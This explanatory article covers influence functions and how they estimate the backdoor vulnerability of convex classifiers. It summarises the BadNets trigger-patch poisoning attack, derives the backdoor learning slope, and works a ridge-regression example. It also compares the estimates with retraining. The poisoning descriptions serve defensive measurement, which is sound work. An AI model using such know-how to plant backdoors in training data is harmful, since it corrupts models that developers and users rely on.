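# Influence-function estimates of training-point effects on test loss, and their use in measuring backdoor vulnerability

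## Backdoor attacks, convex learners and the question asked before training

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed influence functions to find the observations that dominate a regression, and machine learning researchers later used them to trace a model's predictions back to training examples. An attacker who can add examples to a training set can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. A developer can add up the influence of such examples to estimate how quickly a model would begin to learn the backdoor, without training the model on them.

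### Backdoor attacks

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an example in *BadNets* that many later papers reuse. They copied randomly chosen training images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and brightened either a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy. In one version of the attack, they also raised each copy's label by one, so that a copy of a 3 was labelled 4. They then trained a neural network on the original training set plus the copies.

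This network misclassified an average of 0.48% of ordinary test images, compared with 0.50% for the same network trained on clean data. On test images with the bright corner, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. A buyer will normally have only clean images to test the network on, and those tests would not reveal the backdoor.

The bright corner is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The altered copies are poisoned points, and their share of the training set is the poison fraction, p. The two measures of the attack's outcome are clean accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and the backdoor success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label.

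Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process, which is a strong assumption. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, credit other researchers with showing that the attack also works without access to the training process and with far fewer poisoned points. For influence functions, the relevant attacker is one who can only contribute data, because the estimate assumes that the developer's training procedure runs unaltered.

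Backdoors are one kind of data poisoning. Some other poisoning attacks aim only to make the model worse. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on the email filter SpamBayes in which spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence enters the training data and raises the spam scores of legitimate mail. Other attacks aim to cause an error on one particular test input. Neither kind requires the attacker to change anything after training, whereas a backdoor has no effect until someone adds the trigger to an input.

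A drop in clean accuracy often reveals an attack meant to make the model worse overall, but it is almost useless as a sign of a backdoor. For backdoors, a developer has to measure the loss on triggered test inputs, computed against the label the attacker wants.

### Loss, regularization, gradient and Hessian

A classifier computes its predictions from adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and training searches for the parameters that minimize the loss over the training set. Developers usually add a penalty on large parameters, which is called regularization. The regularization strength, λ, sets how much the penalty counts. A larger λ keeps the model simpler, which makes it less able to fit unusual examples.

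The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. At the end of a successful training run, the gradients from all the examples and from the penalty sum to zero, so the parameters stop moving. Adding one more example with a small weight makes the sum nonzero, and the parameters move until the gradient of the rest of the objective cancels the new example's weighted gradient.

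How far a training point can move the parameters depends on the curvature of the training objective, which is given by the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. A small push moves the parameters very little where the objective curves steeply, and much further where it is nearly flat.

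The backdoor trigger is a bright bottom right corner, and Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image. In a linear model that takes raw pixels as input, the weight on a pixel that is zero in every clean image has no effect on the loss on those images, so the penalty constrains that weight but the clean data do not. One would therefore expect λ to have a large effect on how fast such a model learns the trigger.

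### Four convex learners

A learner is convex when its training objective is shaped like a bowl, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The bowl can have a flat bottom, where many solutions are equally good. A squared penalty on the parameters makes the minimum unique because it adds curvature in every direction it covers.

A unique minimum matters because influence describes how the minimum moves when the training data change. If there is only one minimum, this movement has a definite value that anyone can check by retraining. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data can end with different parameters, so a difference between two retrained networks may owe as much to the random starting point as to the removed example. Koh and Liang therefore derive their formula for a strictly convex, twice-differentiable objective, and only afterwards examine what happens when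 those assumptions fail.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, used four convex learners when they turned influence into a measure of backdoor vulnerability. Three of them are linear. They compute a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's features, and assign one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. What separates them is the loss:

- The ridge classifier codes the two classes as +1 and −1 and takes the squared difference between score and code. The curvature of this loss is the same whatever the labels and the current parameters, which makes ridge the easiest case to work by hand. A quirk is that a point on the correct side still incurs a loss if its score overshoots.
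- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and penalizes low probability on the correct label. Points that the model already gets confidently right exert almost no pull, and points that it gets badly wrong exert the most. A 3 with the label 4 belongs to the latter group as far as a clean model is concerned.
- The linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a point lies on the correct side by a sufficient margin. Only points inside the margin or on the wrong side pull on the parameters. Software for SVMs often asks for a constant C in place of λ, where λ = 1/C. The hinge loss also has a kink where it reaches zero, and there the second derivative does not exist, which makes trouble for a formula that needs a Hessian.

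The remaining learner is an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It scores an input by its similarity to training points, which falls with distance at a rate set by the width parameter γ. With a large γ, only nearby training points affect the score, and the boundary between the classes can curve around individual points. With a small γ, each point's effect spreads widely and the boundary is closer to a straight line. The training objective is convex even when the boundary is curved, because the score is a weighted sum and training adjusts only the weights. An RBF SVM has two controls on its complexity, λ and γ, while the linear learners have one.

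Linear classifiers recognize photographs poorly from raw pixels, but Cinà and colleagues point out that convex learners are widely used in industry, need little computation and are easy to interpret. For anyone concerned with neural networks, the better reason to study them is that a convex learner is often trained as the last layer of one. The developer takes a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer on the features it produces. Koh and Liang did this with Inception v3, an image network, and note that training the top layer alone amounts to fitting a logistic regression. In *Backdoor learning curves*, the journal version of their work, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) trained their convex learners on features from a frozen AlexNet, an older image network, for every dataset except MNIST.

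The dark corner case is somewhat different when the network is frozen. A trigger patch alters many of the network's features, and clean images use those features too, so the clean data as well as the penalty now limit the backdoor.

Freezing the early layers also limits the analysis to poison in the data used to train the last layer. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs, then kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a control network built from a clean original lost only about 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. The poison had entered before the user collected any data, so an influence calculation on the last layer does not cover it.

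### Three questions about training data

Koh and Liang began by asking which training points caused an already trained model to make a particular prediction, such as its classification of an image. The answer is a ranking of training points, which is naturally used for explanation or debugging.

A defender who suspects tampering has a different question, namely which points in the dataset are poisoned. Goldblum and colleagues treat the detection of corrupted examples as its own family of defences, and influence can help with this too. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of a spam dataset and used influence to choose which emails a person should check first. This repaired the data with less checking than choosing emails by training loss or at random.

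A vulnerability measure estimates how readily a model would learn a given backdoor. It applies to a dataset, a learner and its settings, when the poisoned points may still be hypothetical. In the journal version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues contrast their interest in vulnerability with Koh and Liang's interest in explaining predictions by example.

The distinction affects how accurate the estimates must be. To explain a prediction or search for poisoned points, the estimates only need to rank the training points correctly within a single model, so it does no harm if they are all three times too large. To compare the vulnerability of a model with λ = 0.01 to that of one with λ = 10, the developer must compare totals across the two models, and an error that varies with λ could reverse the result.

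The phrase "before it is trained" needs qualifying, because the measure requires a trained model. The developer trains on data presumed clean, then assumes a trigger, a target label and a set of poisoned points of a given size, but never trains on those points. Cinà and colleagues give the poisoned points a weight β, which is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the fully poisoned one. The measure is the rate at which the loss on triggered test inputs begins to fall as β increases from 0.

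The developer therefore needs only one clean model for each setting of λ, and can reuse it to test any number of triggers. But the resulting number describes a model paired with an assumed attack, so a low value for one small patch does not show that the model resists a different one. The calculation also assumes that the starting data is clean. If the data already contains the backdoor, the starting model has already learned some of it, and the slope may be small as a result.

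### History of the idea

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the observations are wrong. Andreas Christmann and Van Messem attribute the concept to F. R. Hampel. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg applied a version of it to regression in 1980 to detect cases with an outsized effect on the fitted line. Koh and Liang mention an experiment from the 1980 paper with 24 observations and ten parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

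Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, extended influence functions to classifiers and gave conditions under which they exist and stay bounded. Their cases include SVMs, kernel logistic regression and least squares. A bound limits the rate at which any single example, however strange, can shift the classifier. But it is a weak defence against backdoors, because the attacker adds many poisoned points that shift the classifier in the same direction, and their small influences add up.

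Koh and Liang made the calculation practical for larger models in 2017. They also remarked that developers could use the magnitude of influence to quantify how vulnerable a model is to attacks on its training set. This is an obvious precursor to the backdoor measure, but the quantity they meant was the effect of altering the pixels of an image already in the training set. Their attacks aimed to cause errors on chosen test images and used no trigger.

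Cinà and colleagues took up the idea for backdoors four years later. They came to it from incremental learning, meaning work on updating an SVM as examples arrive. They found that the slope of their curve at β = 0 equals a sum of Koh and Liang's pairwise influences. A short workshop version, also titled *Backdoor Learning Curves*, by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, covers only convex learners and leaves open whether the findings carry over to deeper models. The 2024 article adds neural networks. Cinà and colleagues judged the influence formula too unstable for these networks, so they estimated the slope by training at small values of β.

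## How influence on test loss is derived and turned into a backdoor measure

The derivation starts from the fact that the gradients sum to zero at the minimum. After a small change in the training data, they must sum to zero again at the new minimum, and this condition determines in which direction and how fast the parameters move.

### The influence of one training point

The model's parameters are w, the loss on a point z is L(z, w), and the whole training objective, including the penalty, is R(w). The trained parameters ŵ minimize R, so ∇R(ŵ) = 0, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w.

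Now add the loss on z to the objective with a small weight ε. The new minimum, ŵ(ε), is the lowest point of R(w) + εL(z, w), and there the gradient is again zero:

∇R(ŵ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, ŵ(ε)) = 0

Since this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. Differentiating ∇R gives the Hessian H times the rate at which the parameters move. Differentiating the other term gives ∇L(z, ŵ), plus a piece that still has ε in front of it and so vanishes at ε = 0. This leaves

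H · dŵ/dε + ∇L(z, ŵ) = 0

and therefore

dŵ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ)

The last step requires H to be invertible, which it is when the objective curves upward in every direction. This is why strict convexity matters. The minus sign means that the parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for how much that move raises the loss on the other data.

Koh and Liang get the same result from a Taylor expansion and describe it as a single Newton step. A Newton step replaces the objective with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to its minimum. They call their derivation "not fully rigorous" and refer readers to statistics textbooks for the exact conditions.

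The developer cares about the loss on a test point, and this depends on ε only through the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the test point's own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

dL(z_test)/dε = −∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

This is the influence of z on the test loss. A negative value means that giving z more weight lowers the test loss. When the test point carries a trigger and the loss is computed against the attacker's label, a negative influence means that z helps the attacker.

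The formula covers both removing an existing point and adding a new one. Koh and Liang's objective is an average over n training points, so each point has a weight of 1/n, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. A hypothetical poisoned point has zero weight before it is added, so H contains only the curvature from the clean data and the penalty.

### Reading the formula for logistic regression

The general formula becomes easier to interpret for a particular learner. For logistic regression with labels y = +1 or −1, let σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that the model gives label y the probability σ(y w·x). Koh and Liang show that the influence is then

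−y_test · y · σ(−y_test w·x_test) · σ(−y w·x) · x_testᵀH⁻¹x

The product of the labels is +1 when they agree, as they do for a poisoned point and a triggered test point, which both have the attacker's label.

The factor σ(−y w·x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the point does not have. It is 0.01 for an ordinary training image that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence. For a poisoned image that the model still assigns to its original class with 99% confidence, it is 0.99, so the loss gradient is 99 times as large as for an ordinary image of the same norm. A triggered test image labeled with the attacker's class has a similar factor, because the clean model still assigns it to its original class. The product of the two factors is about 0.98 for a poisoned training image and a triggered test image, and 0.0001 for two ordinary images.

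The remaining factor, x_testᵀH⁻¹x, measures how similar the two inputs are, giving much more weight to similarity along directions of low curvature. It multiplies the two inputs' components along each principal direction of the Hessian, divides each product by the curvature in that direction, and sums the results. If both inputs have a component of 1 along a direction, that direction adds 0.01 to the total when its curvature is 100, and 10 when its curvature is 0.1.

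A trigger tends to lie in directions of low curvature. For the dark corner, the curvature comes from the penalty alone. When a frozen network's features replace the pixels, the clean data also add curvature, but only a little in directions where the clean features barely vary.

In logistic regression, λ also affects the curvature contributed by the clean data. A clean image whose label has probability q under the model contributes curvature in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Weak regularization allows large parameters, which make the model confident and so reduce curvature even in directions where the clean data vary a lot. Lowering λ therefore reduces resistance directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, through the data.

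Koh and Liang tested whether all of these factors are necessary by leaving some out, using logistic regression to separate 1s from 7s in MNIST. Without the training-loss factor, the calculation overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. Without H⁻¹, every training image appeared helpful if it had the test image's label and harmful otherwise, because pixel values are never negative and so the plain dot product of two images cannot be negative either. In fact, many of the harmful training images had the same label as the test image.

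Leaving out H⁻¹ would be particularly misleading for backdoors. A 3 × 3 patch covers nine of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the overlapping strokes of two digits can easily contribute more to the dot product than the patch. The patch contributes more than the strokes only after H⁻¹ divides by the curvature.

### From one point to the backdoor learning slope

An attacker adds a group of points, and Cinà and colleagues introduce them all together through the weight β. They minimize

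L(clean, w) + βL(poison, w) + λΩ(w)

where Ω(w) is the penalty, for example the squared length of w. The minimum ŵ(β) moves as β rises from 0 to 1, and the backdoor learning curve records the loss on the triggered test points along the way.

The derivation follows the same steps as before, with β in place of ε. At the minimum,

∇L(clean) + β∇L(poison) + λ∇Ω = 0

Differentiating with respect to β and setting β = 0 gives H · dŵ/dβ + ∇L(poison) = 0. Here H is the Hessian of the clean loss plus the penalty, with nothing from the poison. Solving for dŵ/dβ and applying the chain rule gives the raw slope:

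raw slope = −∇L(triggered test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(poison)

If the loss on a group is the sum of its members' losses, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Multiplying out the expression then gives one term for each pair of a triggered test point and a poisoned training point, each with the form of a pairwise influence. Adding these influences involves no approximation when β = 0.

Cinà and colleagues write that the slope equals the plain double sum of Koh and Liang's influences, but this is true only up to a constant factor. Koh and Liang average the training losses, so their Hessian is n times smaller than the Hessian of a sum and their influences are n times larger. They also include the penalty in the loss on each point, so raising a point's weight raises the weight of a share of the penalty too. Cinà and colleagues keep the penalty separate, so β multiplies only the loss on the poison.

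The raw slope is negative when the model is learning the backdoor, and it can be any size. Cinà and colleagues wanted a number that rises with vulnerability and that they could compare across classifiers, so they defined the backdoor learning slope as

θ = −(2/π) arctan(raw slope)

The arctangent, scaled by 2/π, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A raw slope of −1 becomes θ = 0.5, a slope of −10 becomes 0.94, and a slope of −100 becomes 0.99. This preserves the order of the slopes but nearly removes the differences between steep ones.

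A negative θ would mean that the poison makes the model worse at the backdoor. This could happen if the triggered test images differ enough from the poisoned training images, but not if the developer tests on the poisoned points themselves, because the two gradients are then identical and H⁻¹ is positive definite.

### Adding points to a support vector machine gradually

The idea of raising a weight from zero while keeping the solution optimal comes from work on SVMs. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2001) described how to add one example to a trained SVM and obtain the exact solution for the enlarged dataset without retraining from scratch.

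A trained SVM gives each training point a coefficient between 0 and C. Points beyond the margin on the correct side have a coefficient of 0 and don't affect the classifier. Points exactly on the margin have a coefficient in between, and points that violate the margin have the maximum, C. Cauwenberghs and Poggio start the new point's coefficient at 0 and raise it slowly. As it rises, they adjust the coefficients of the points on the margin so that every older point still satisfies the optimality conditions. They call this adding a point "adiabatically", a physics term for a change slow enough that the system stays in equilibrium.

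The adjustments are proportional to the increase in the new coefficient, so one linear calculation covers a stretch of the path. The stretch ends when a point changes category, for example when a point that violated the margin reaches it. The algorithm then updates its lists and computes new proportions. It reaches the full solution in a finite number of steps. Running it backwards removes a point, which gives an exact leave-one-out result without retraining for each point.

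Cauwenberghs and Poggio point out that an earlier approximation by other researchers amounts to extending the slope of the path's first straight stretch all the way to the end. They judge the results satisfactory in most cases but not all, since later changes of category can bend the path.

Planting a backdoor usually takes more than one poisoned point. In *Multiple Incremental Decremental Learning of Support Vector Machines*, Karasuyama and Takeuchi (2009) observed that repeating the single-point method for each new point is slow, and gave a method that adds or removes several points at once. *Suboptimal Solution Path Algorithm for Support Vector Machine* (2011) gives every training point its own value of C and follows the solution as these values change in a chosen direction. If the direction raises C only for the poisoned points, starting from zero, then the distance along it corresponds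 to β.

For an SVM, then, a developer could trace the entire backdoor learning curve exactly instead of relying on its initial slope. With only one poisoned point, raising β increases that point's pull while it violates the margin. Once the point reaches the margin, raising β further changes nothing, because the optimal coefficient is already below the new maximum. The curve can therefore start steep and then flatten.

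### Solving with the Hessian

Most of the computation goes into H⁻¹. For n training points and p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For a linear classifier on two MNIST digits, with 784 parameters and the 1,500 training images that Cinà and colleagues used, this is about 1.4 billion operations, or around a second on an ordinary laptop. Koh and Liang's ten-class MNIST model, with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, requires roughly 4 trillion, which is still feasible. For a network with millions of parameters, even storing the Hessian is impractical.

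A developer needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, not the full inverse. Koh and Liang compute s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for a test point and then take the dot product of s with the gradient of each training point. The backdoor measure takes even less computation, because the developer can sum the gradients of all the triggered test points, solve for the product of H⁻¹ with this sum once, and take a single dot product with the total gradient of the poisoned points. With 500 test points and 150 poisoned points, this replaces 75,000 pairwise influences. Since H does not depend on the trigger, the developer can reuse one factorization for all triggers.

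For larger models, Koh and Liang use a known technique that multiplies the Hessian by a vector without forming the Hessian. For one training point, this takes about as long as computing a gradient. They give two ways to find s.

Conjugate gradients is an iterative method that computes H⁻¹v, where v is the test gradient, by finding the s that minimizes ½sᵀHs − vᵀs. Each iteration passes through the whole training set and takes on the order of np operations, or about 430 million for the ten-class MNIST model. An exact answer can take as many as p iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

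The stochastic estimate avoids even these passes. It uses the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which converges if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. The calculation starts from v. Each step multiplies the current estimate by I − H and adds v, using the Hessian of one randomly chosen training point in place of H. The estimate settles after t steps, and averaging over r repeats reduces the noise. Koh and Liang used r = 10 and t = 5,000 on the ten-class model, for a total of 50,000 single-point multiplications, fewer than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential points.

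The series can be inaccurate when the target is a backdoor. Stopping after t steps recovers, on average, a share 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ⁺¹ of the true value in a direction with curvature h. With t = 5,000, this is practically everything for h = 0.01, but only 39% for h = 0.0001. The trigger lies in the flat directions, and weak regularization leaves these very flat. Stopping too early therefore understates vulnerability most for the most vulnerable models. For a small convex learner, solving the linear system directly avoids the problem.

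A developer can also check the whole calculation without a Hessian by retraining at a small β, such as 0.01, and dividing the change in loss by β.

### A worked example with ridge regression

A dataset with two features is small enough to work through by hand. The first feature identifies the class, and the second is the trigger, which is zero in all the clean data. The clean data consist of five points at (1, 0) labelled +1 and five at (−1, 0) labelled −1. The attacker adds one point at (−1, t) labelled +1, where t is the strength of the trigger. Apart from the trigger, this point looks like a member of the negative class. It is also the triggered test point.

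The learner is a ridge classifier with the training objective ½Σ(y − w·x)² + (λ/2)‖w‖². Each clean point has an error of size 1 − w₁, so the clean objective is

5(1 − w₁)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = 10/(10 + λ), which we call a, and w₂ = 0, so the trigger has no effect on the clean model's output. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 + λ for the class feature and λ for the trigger feature.

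The clean model gives the poisoned point a score of −a, while its label is +1, so the error is 1 + a. The gradient of its loss is (1 + a) times the vector (1, −t). Putting this gradient on both sides of H⁻¹ gives

raw slope = −(1 + a)²(1/(10 + λ) + t²/λ)

The high losses on the training point and the test point each contribute one factor of (1 + a), which gives (1 + a)². In the bracket, ten clean points and the penalty limit changes to the weight on the class feature, while only the penalty limits changes to the weight on the trigger.

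Ridge regression also allows an exact answer for every β, which makes it possible to check the slope against retraining. Let b stand for the bracket, x for the poisoned point and r for the error on it after retraining. The zero-gradient condition says that the parameters have moved by βr·H⁻¹x. This movement raises the score of the poisoned point by βrb, so r = (1 + a) − βrb, and hence

r = (1 + a)/(1 + βb)

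The loss is r²/2 and the score is 1 − r. The backdoor works when the score is positive.

| | λ = 1, t = 1 | λ = 10, t = 1 | λ = 10, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw slope | −3.98 | −0.34 | −2.14 |
| θ | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Triggered point's score, clean model | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Triggered point's score, retrained at β = 1 | +0.09 | −0.30 | +0.23 |
| Does the backdoor work? | yes | no | yes |
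| Loss, clean model | 1.82 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Loss at β = 1, straight-line forecast | −2.15 | 0.79 | −1.01 |
| Loss at β = 1, retrained | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The clean points stay on the correct side in all three cases, with w₁ at 0.83, 0.43 and 0.46 after retraining. Clean accuracy is 100% whether or not the backdoor works.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the slope about twelve times smaller. Most of the drop comes from the bracket, which falls from 1.09 to 0.15. The rest comes from the lower starting loss, because a more strongly regularized model classifies the triggered point as negative with less confidence. The attacker can almost cancel the tenfold increase in λ by making the trigger three times as strong, because t enters as t²/λ.

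### Why a straight line fails as a forecast

The slope does not reliably predict the final loss when it is used to extrapolate in a straight line from the clean model's loss to β = 1. With λ = 10 and t = 1, the extrapolation gives 0.79, fairly close to the true value of 0.85. With λ = 1 and t = 1, it gives −2.15, which is impossible for a squared loss, while the true value is 0.42.

The forecast assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate, which alone would put the score at 1.17 instead of 0.09. It also treats the loss as linear, which takes the forecast below zero. The initial rate omits the curvature that the added point brings to the objective. Koh and Liang's expansion has a term for this curvature, but the influence formula drops it because it is negligible for a tiny ε. In ridge regression, keeping the term would give the exact parameters. As β grows, the error on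 the poisoned point shrinks, so its pull on the parameters weakens and the curve flattens.

Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the linear approximation can fail when retraining would move the parameters far, and that influence functions do not certify robustness. The worked example is consistent with the first warning. With λ = 1, the parameters move by 0.92, slightly more than the length of the original parameter vector. With λ = 10 and t = 1, they move by only 0.15.

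Ridge regression is a partial exception to the warning about certification. If the developer tests on the poisoned points themselves, the backdoor learning curve is convex, so it never falls below the straight-line forecast. The forecast can therefore overstate the backdoor's success but not understate it. In the worked example, the backdoor works only if the loss falls below 0.5, so a forecast of 0.79 proves that this attack fails. A forecast below 0.5 would not show whether the attack succeeds. The proof applies only to the exact poisoned points tested, not to other triggered images, and it does not hold for every loss function.

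The slope can also rank two settings in the wrong order. θ is 0.84 for the model with λ = 1 and t = 1 and 0.72 for the model with λ = 10 and t = 3, which makes the first look more vulnerable. But the backdoor starts working at β = 0.83 in the first model and at β = 0.53 in the second. The first model's loss starts higher and falls faster, but its score also starts further from the point where the predicted label changes, at −0.91 instead of −0.50. The slope measures how fast the loss falls, so a developer who wants to know when the label changes also needs the starting score.

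### What the value of θ depends on

The arctangent bounds the slope, but the same value of θ can mean different things in different models. In the worked example, the trigger strength at which the attack just succeeds gives θ = 0.81 with λ = 1 and θ = 0.54 with λ = 10. A value of 0.7 would therefore mean a failed backdoor in one model and a working one in the other.

θ also depends on the units of the loss. Dropping the factor ½ from both the squared error and the penalty leaves the trained model unchanged but doubles every loss and the raw slope. For λ = 10 and t = 1, this raises θ from 0.21 to 0.38. Comparing a ridge classifier's θ with a logistic regression's is harder still, because squared error and log loss have no common unit.

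Whether the developer sums or averages the losses affects θ even more. Under Koh and Liang's convention of averaging over the ten clean points, with the penalty scaled to leave the model unchanged, the raw slopes are ten times larger. The failed backdoor then gets θ = 0.82, almost what the successful one with λ = 1 gets when the losses are summed. In the first version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues define the loss on the triggered test points as a sum, so θ also grows with the size of the test set. With 100 copies of the test point, the failed backdoor would have θ = 0.98.

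If L(poison) is averaged separately over the poisoned points, 100 identical copies have the same loss as one, so the slope doesn't change when the attacker adds more. With a sum, the slope grows in proportion to the number of copies, and β = 1 corresponds to ordinary training on the combined data. The first version of the paper also writes a sum here. Studying the effect of the poison fraction p requires a sum or a convention that divides all the losses by the same number.

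The value of λ is ambiguous in the same way. If the software averages the ten clean losses but leaves the penalty unchanged, λ = 1 gives the same model as λ = 10 in the worked example. Two studies may therefore report the same λ for quite different models.

Researchers can still compare values of θ within a single study, where the loss, the test set and the normalization stay fixed while λ or the trigger changes, but a value from one paper is of very little use for judging a model in another.

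Interactions among poisoned points are a separate source of error that no choice of units removes. When λ = 10 and t = 1, one poisoned point lowers the loss by 0.27 and the backdoor fails. Four identical copies lower the loss by 0.69 and the backdoor works, with a score of +0.06. The four would lower the loss by 1.10 if each had the same effect as the first, but each copy reduces the error left for the others to correct. Adding up the single influences predicts a fall of 1.35, which is more than the entire starting loss of 1.13. Poisoned points that differ from one another can interact less regularly, so the error for a group needs to be checked against retraining.

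## How closely the estimates match retraining

Ridge regression gives an exact answer for every β. For most other learners, checking an influence estimate means removing a training point, training again and measuring how much the test loss changes (leave-one-out retraining). Convex learners train quickly enough that this can be repeated hundreds of times.

### Removing one point

Koh and Liang ran this test on their ten-class MNIST model, a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They multiplied each training image's influence by −1/55,000 to predict how removing that image would change the loss. Then they removed the images one at a time, retraining the model each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and Koh and Liang found the same pattern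 for other test images.

The conditions favoured a close match, because one image in 55,000 hardly changes the training objective and the model had about seven images for every parameter. The test also left out the many images with little influence. This omission matters less for backdoors, because poisoned points have a high loss under a clean model and so tend to be influential.

### Why the hinge loss breaks the estimate

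Koh and Liang repeated the comparison on the 100 most influential training images for a linear SVM that separated 1s from 7s. The SVM's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where s = 1. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero and computed the influences, the estimates were far too large.

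The influence formula uses the second derivative to estimate how the gradient of a point's loss changes as the parameters move. A point with s = 0.99 and a point with s = −3 have the same gradient with respect to s, and both have a second derivative of zero. But a tiny change in the parameters is enough to move the first point past the kink, where its gradient becomes zero. The formula misses this because it treats both gradients as constant.

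The penalty in this SVM was 0.005‖w‖², so with the hinge's second derivative set to zero, the Hessian was 0.01 times the identity matrix. Multiplying by H⁻¹ then only scales everything by 100, so a backdoor measure based on the estimate undervalues a small trigger patch just as it would without H⁻¹.

To repair the estimate, Koh and Liang replaced the hinge with a smooth approximation:

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + e^((1 − s)/t))

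A smooth version of the hinge loss, which approaches the original as t goes to zero, was used only to calculate influence for an SVM that had already been trained. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1.

The smooth loss has a curvature of 1/(4t) at s = 1, which is 250 when t = 0.001. Just 0.01 away from that point, the curvature is about 0.05. Training points on the margin therefore strongly resist changes to the parameters, while the rest hardly resist at all. An exact SVM solution behaves in much the same way when a new point is added, adjusting to keep the margin points on the margin. A very small t is risky because a margin point that the training software has placed slightly off the margin would lose nearly all its curvature.

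### Removing whole groups

A backdoor usually needs many poisoned points, and they resemble one another. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether summed influences still work when a whole group of points leaves the training set. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features |
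|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict readmission to hospital | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Identify spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Tell images of dogs from images of fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognize ten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

Some groups of training points were chosen to try to make the estimates fail. These were groups of points that shared a feature value, clustered together by their features or gradients, or had large positive or large negative influence on the same test point. For comparison, other groups were drawn at random from a single class or from the whole dataset. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. There were about 1,700 groups for each dataset, and each required a new training run.

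The sizes of the estimates were often badly wrong, but their order was mostly right. Koh and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in exactly the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, whether they measured the model's score on a test point, the test loss or the loss on the removed points. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

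These correlations may overstate the accuracy of the estimates because each covers groups of very different sizes. Removing 25% of the data generally has a larger effect than removing 0.25%, and the estimate is also larger, so some of the agreement probably reflects size alone. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by including small groups with both high and low average influence, but they did not report correlations for each size separately. People comparing two backdoor attacks will often hold the number of poisoned points fixed, which is a harder test because differences in size can't contribute to the agreement.

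They also looked at groups that arise naturally. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid contributors, they estimated the effect of removing all of one contributor's examples. The rank correlation with retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. The most prolific contributor wrote 35,000 of the 392,702 examples, which were estimated to make the model worse on the test set overall. Retraining without them confirmed this.

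### Why the order usually survives, and when it fails

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues compared influence with a full Newton step. Both multiply the removed points' gradients by an inverse Hessian. Influence uses the Hessian of the full training loss, whereas the Newton step first subtracts the removed points' curvature from it. The Newton step was close to retraining on most of the datasets, with larger errors on Diabetes. Most of the error in influence therefore comes from using a Hessian that still includes the removed points.

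For k identical copies of a point in a linear model, the difference is a single factor. Let c be the second derivative of the loss at that point with respect to the score, and let h = c·xᵀH⁻¹x. This quantity is called the point's leverage, and it is roughly the share of the curvature in the point's direction that the point itself supplies. The Newton estimate of the change in a test score is then

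influence / (1 − kh)

Removing the copies has twice the predicted effect if they supply half of the curvature in their direction, and ten times the predicted effect if they supply 90%. The estimates still rank the groups correctly as long as this share, kh, is similar for all of them or larger for the groups with larger estimates.

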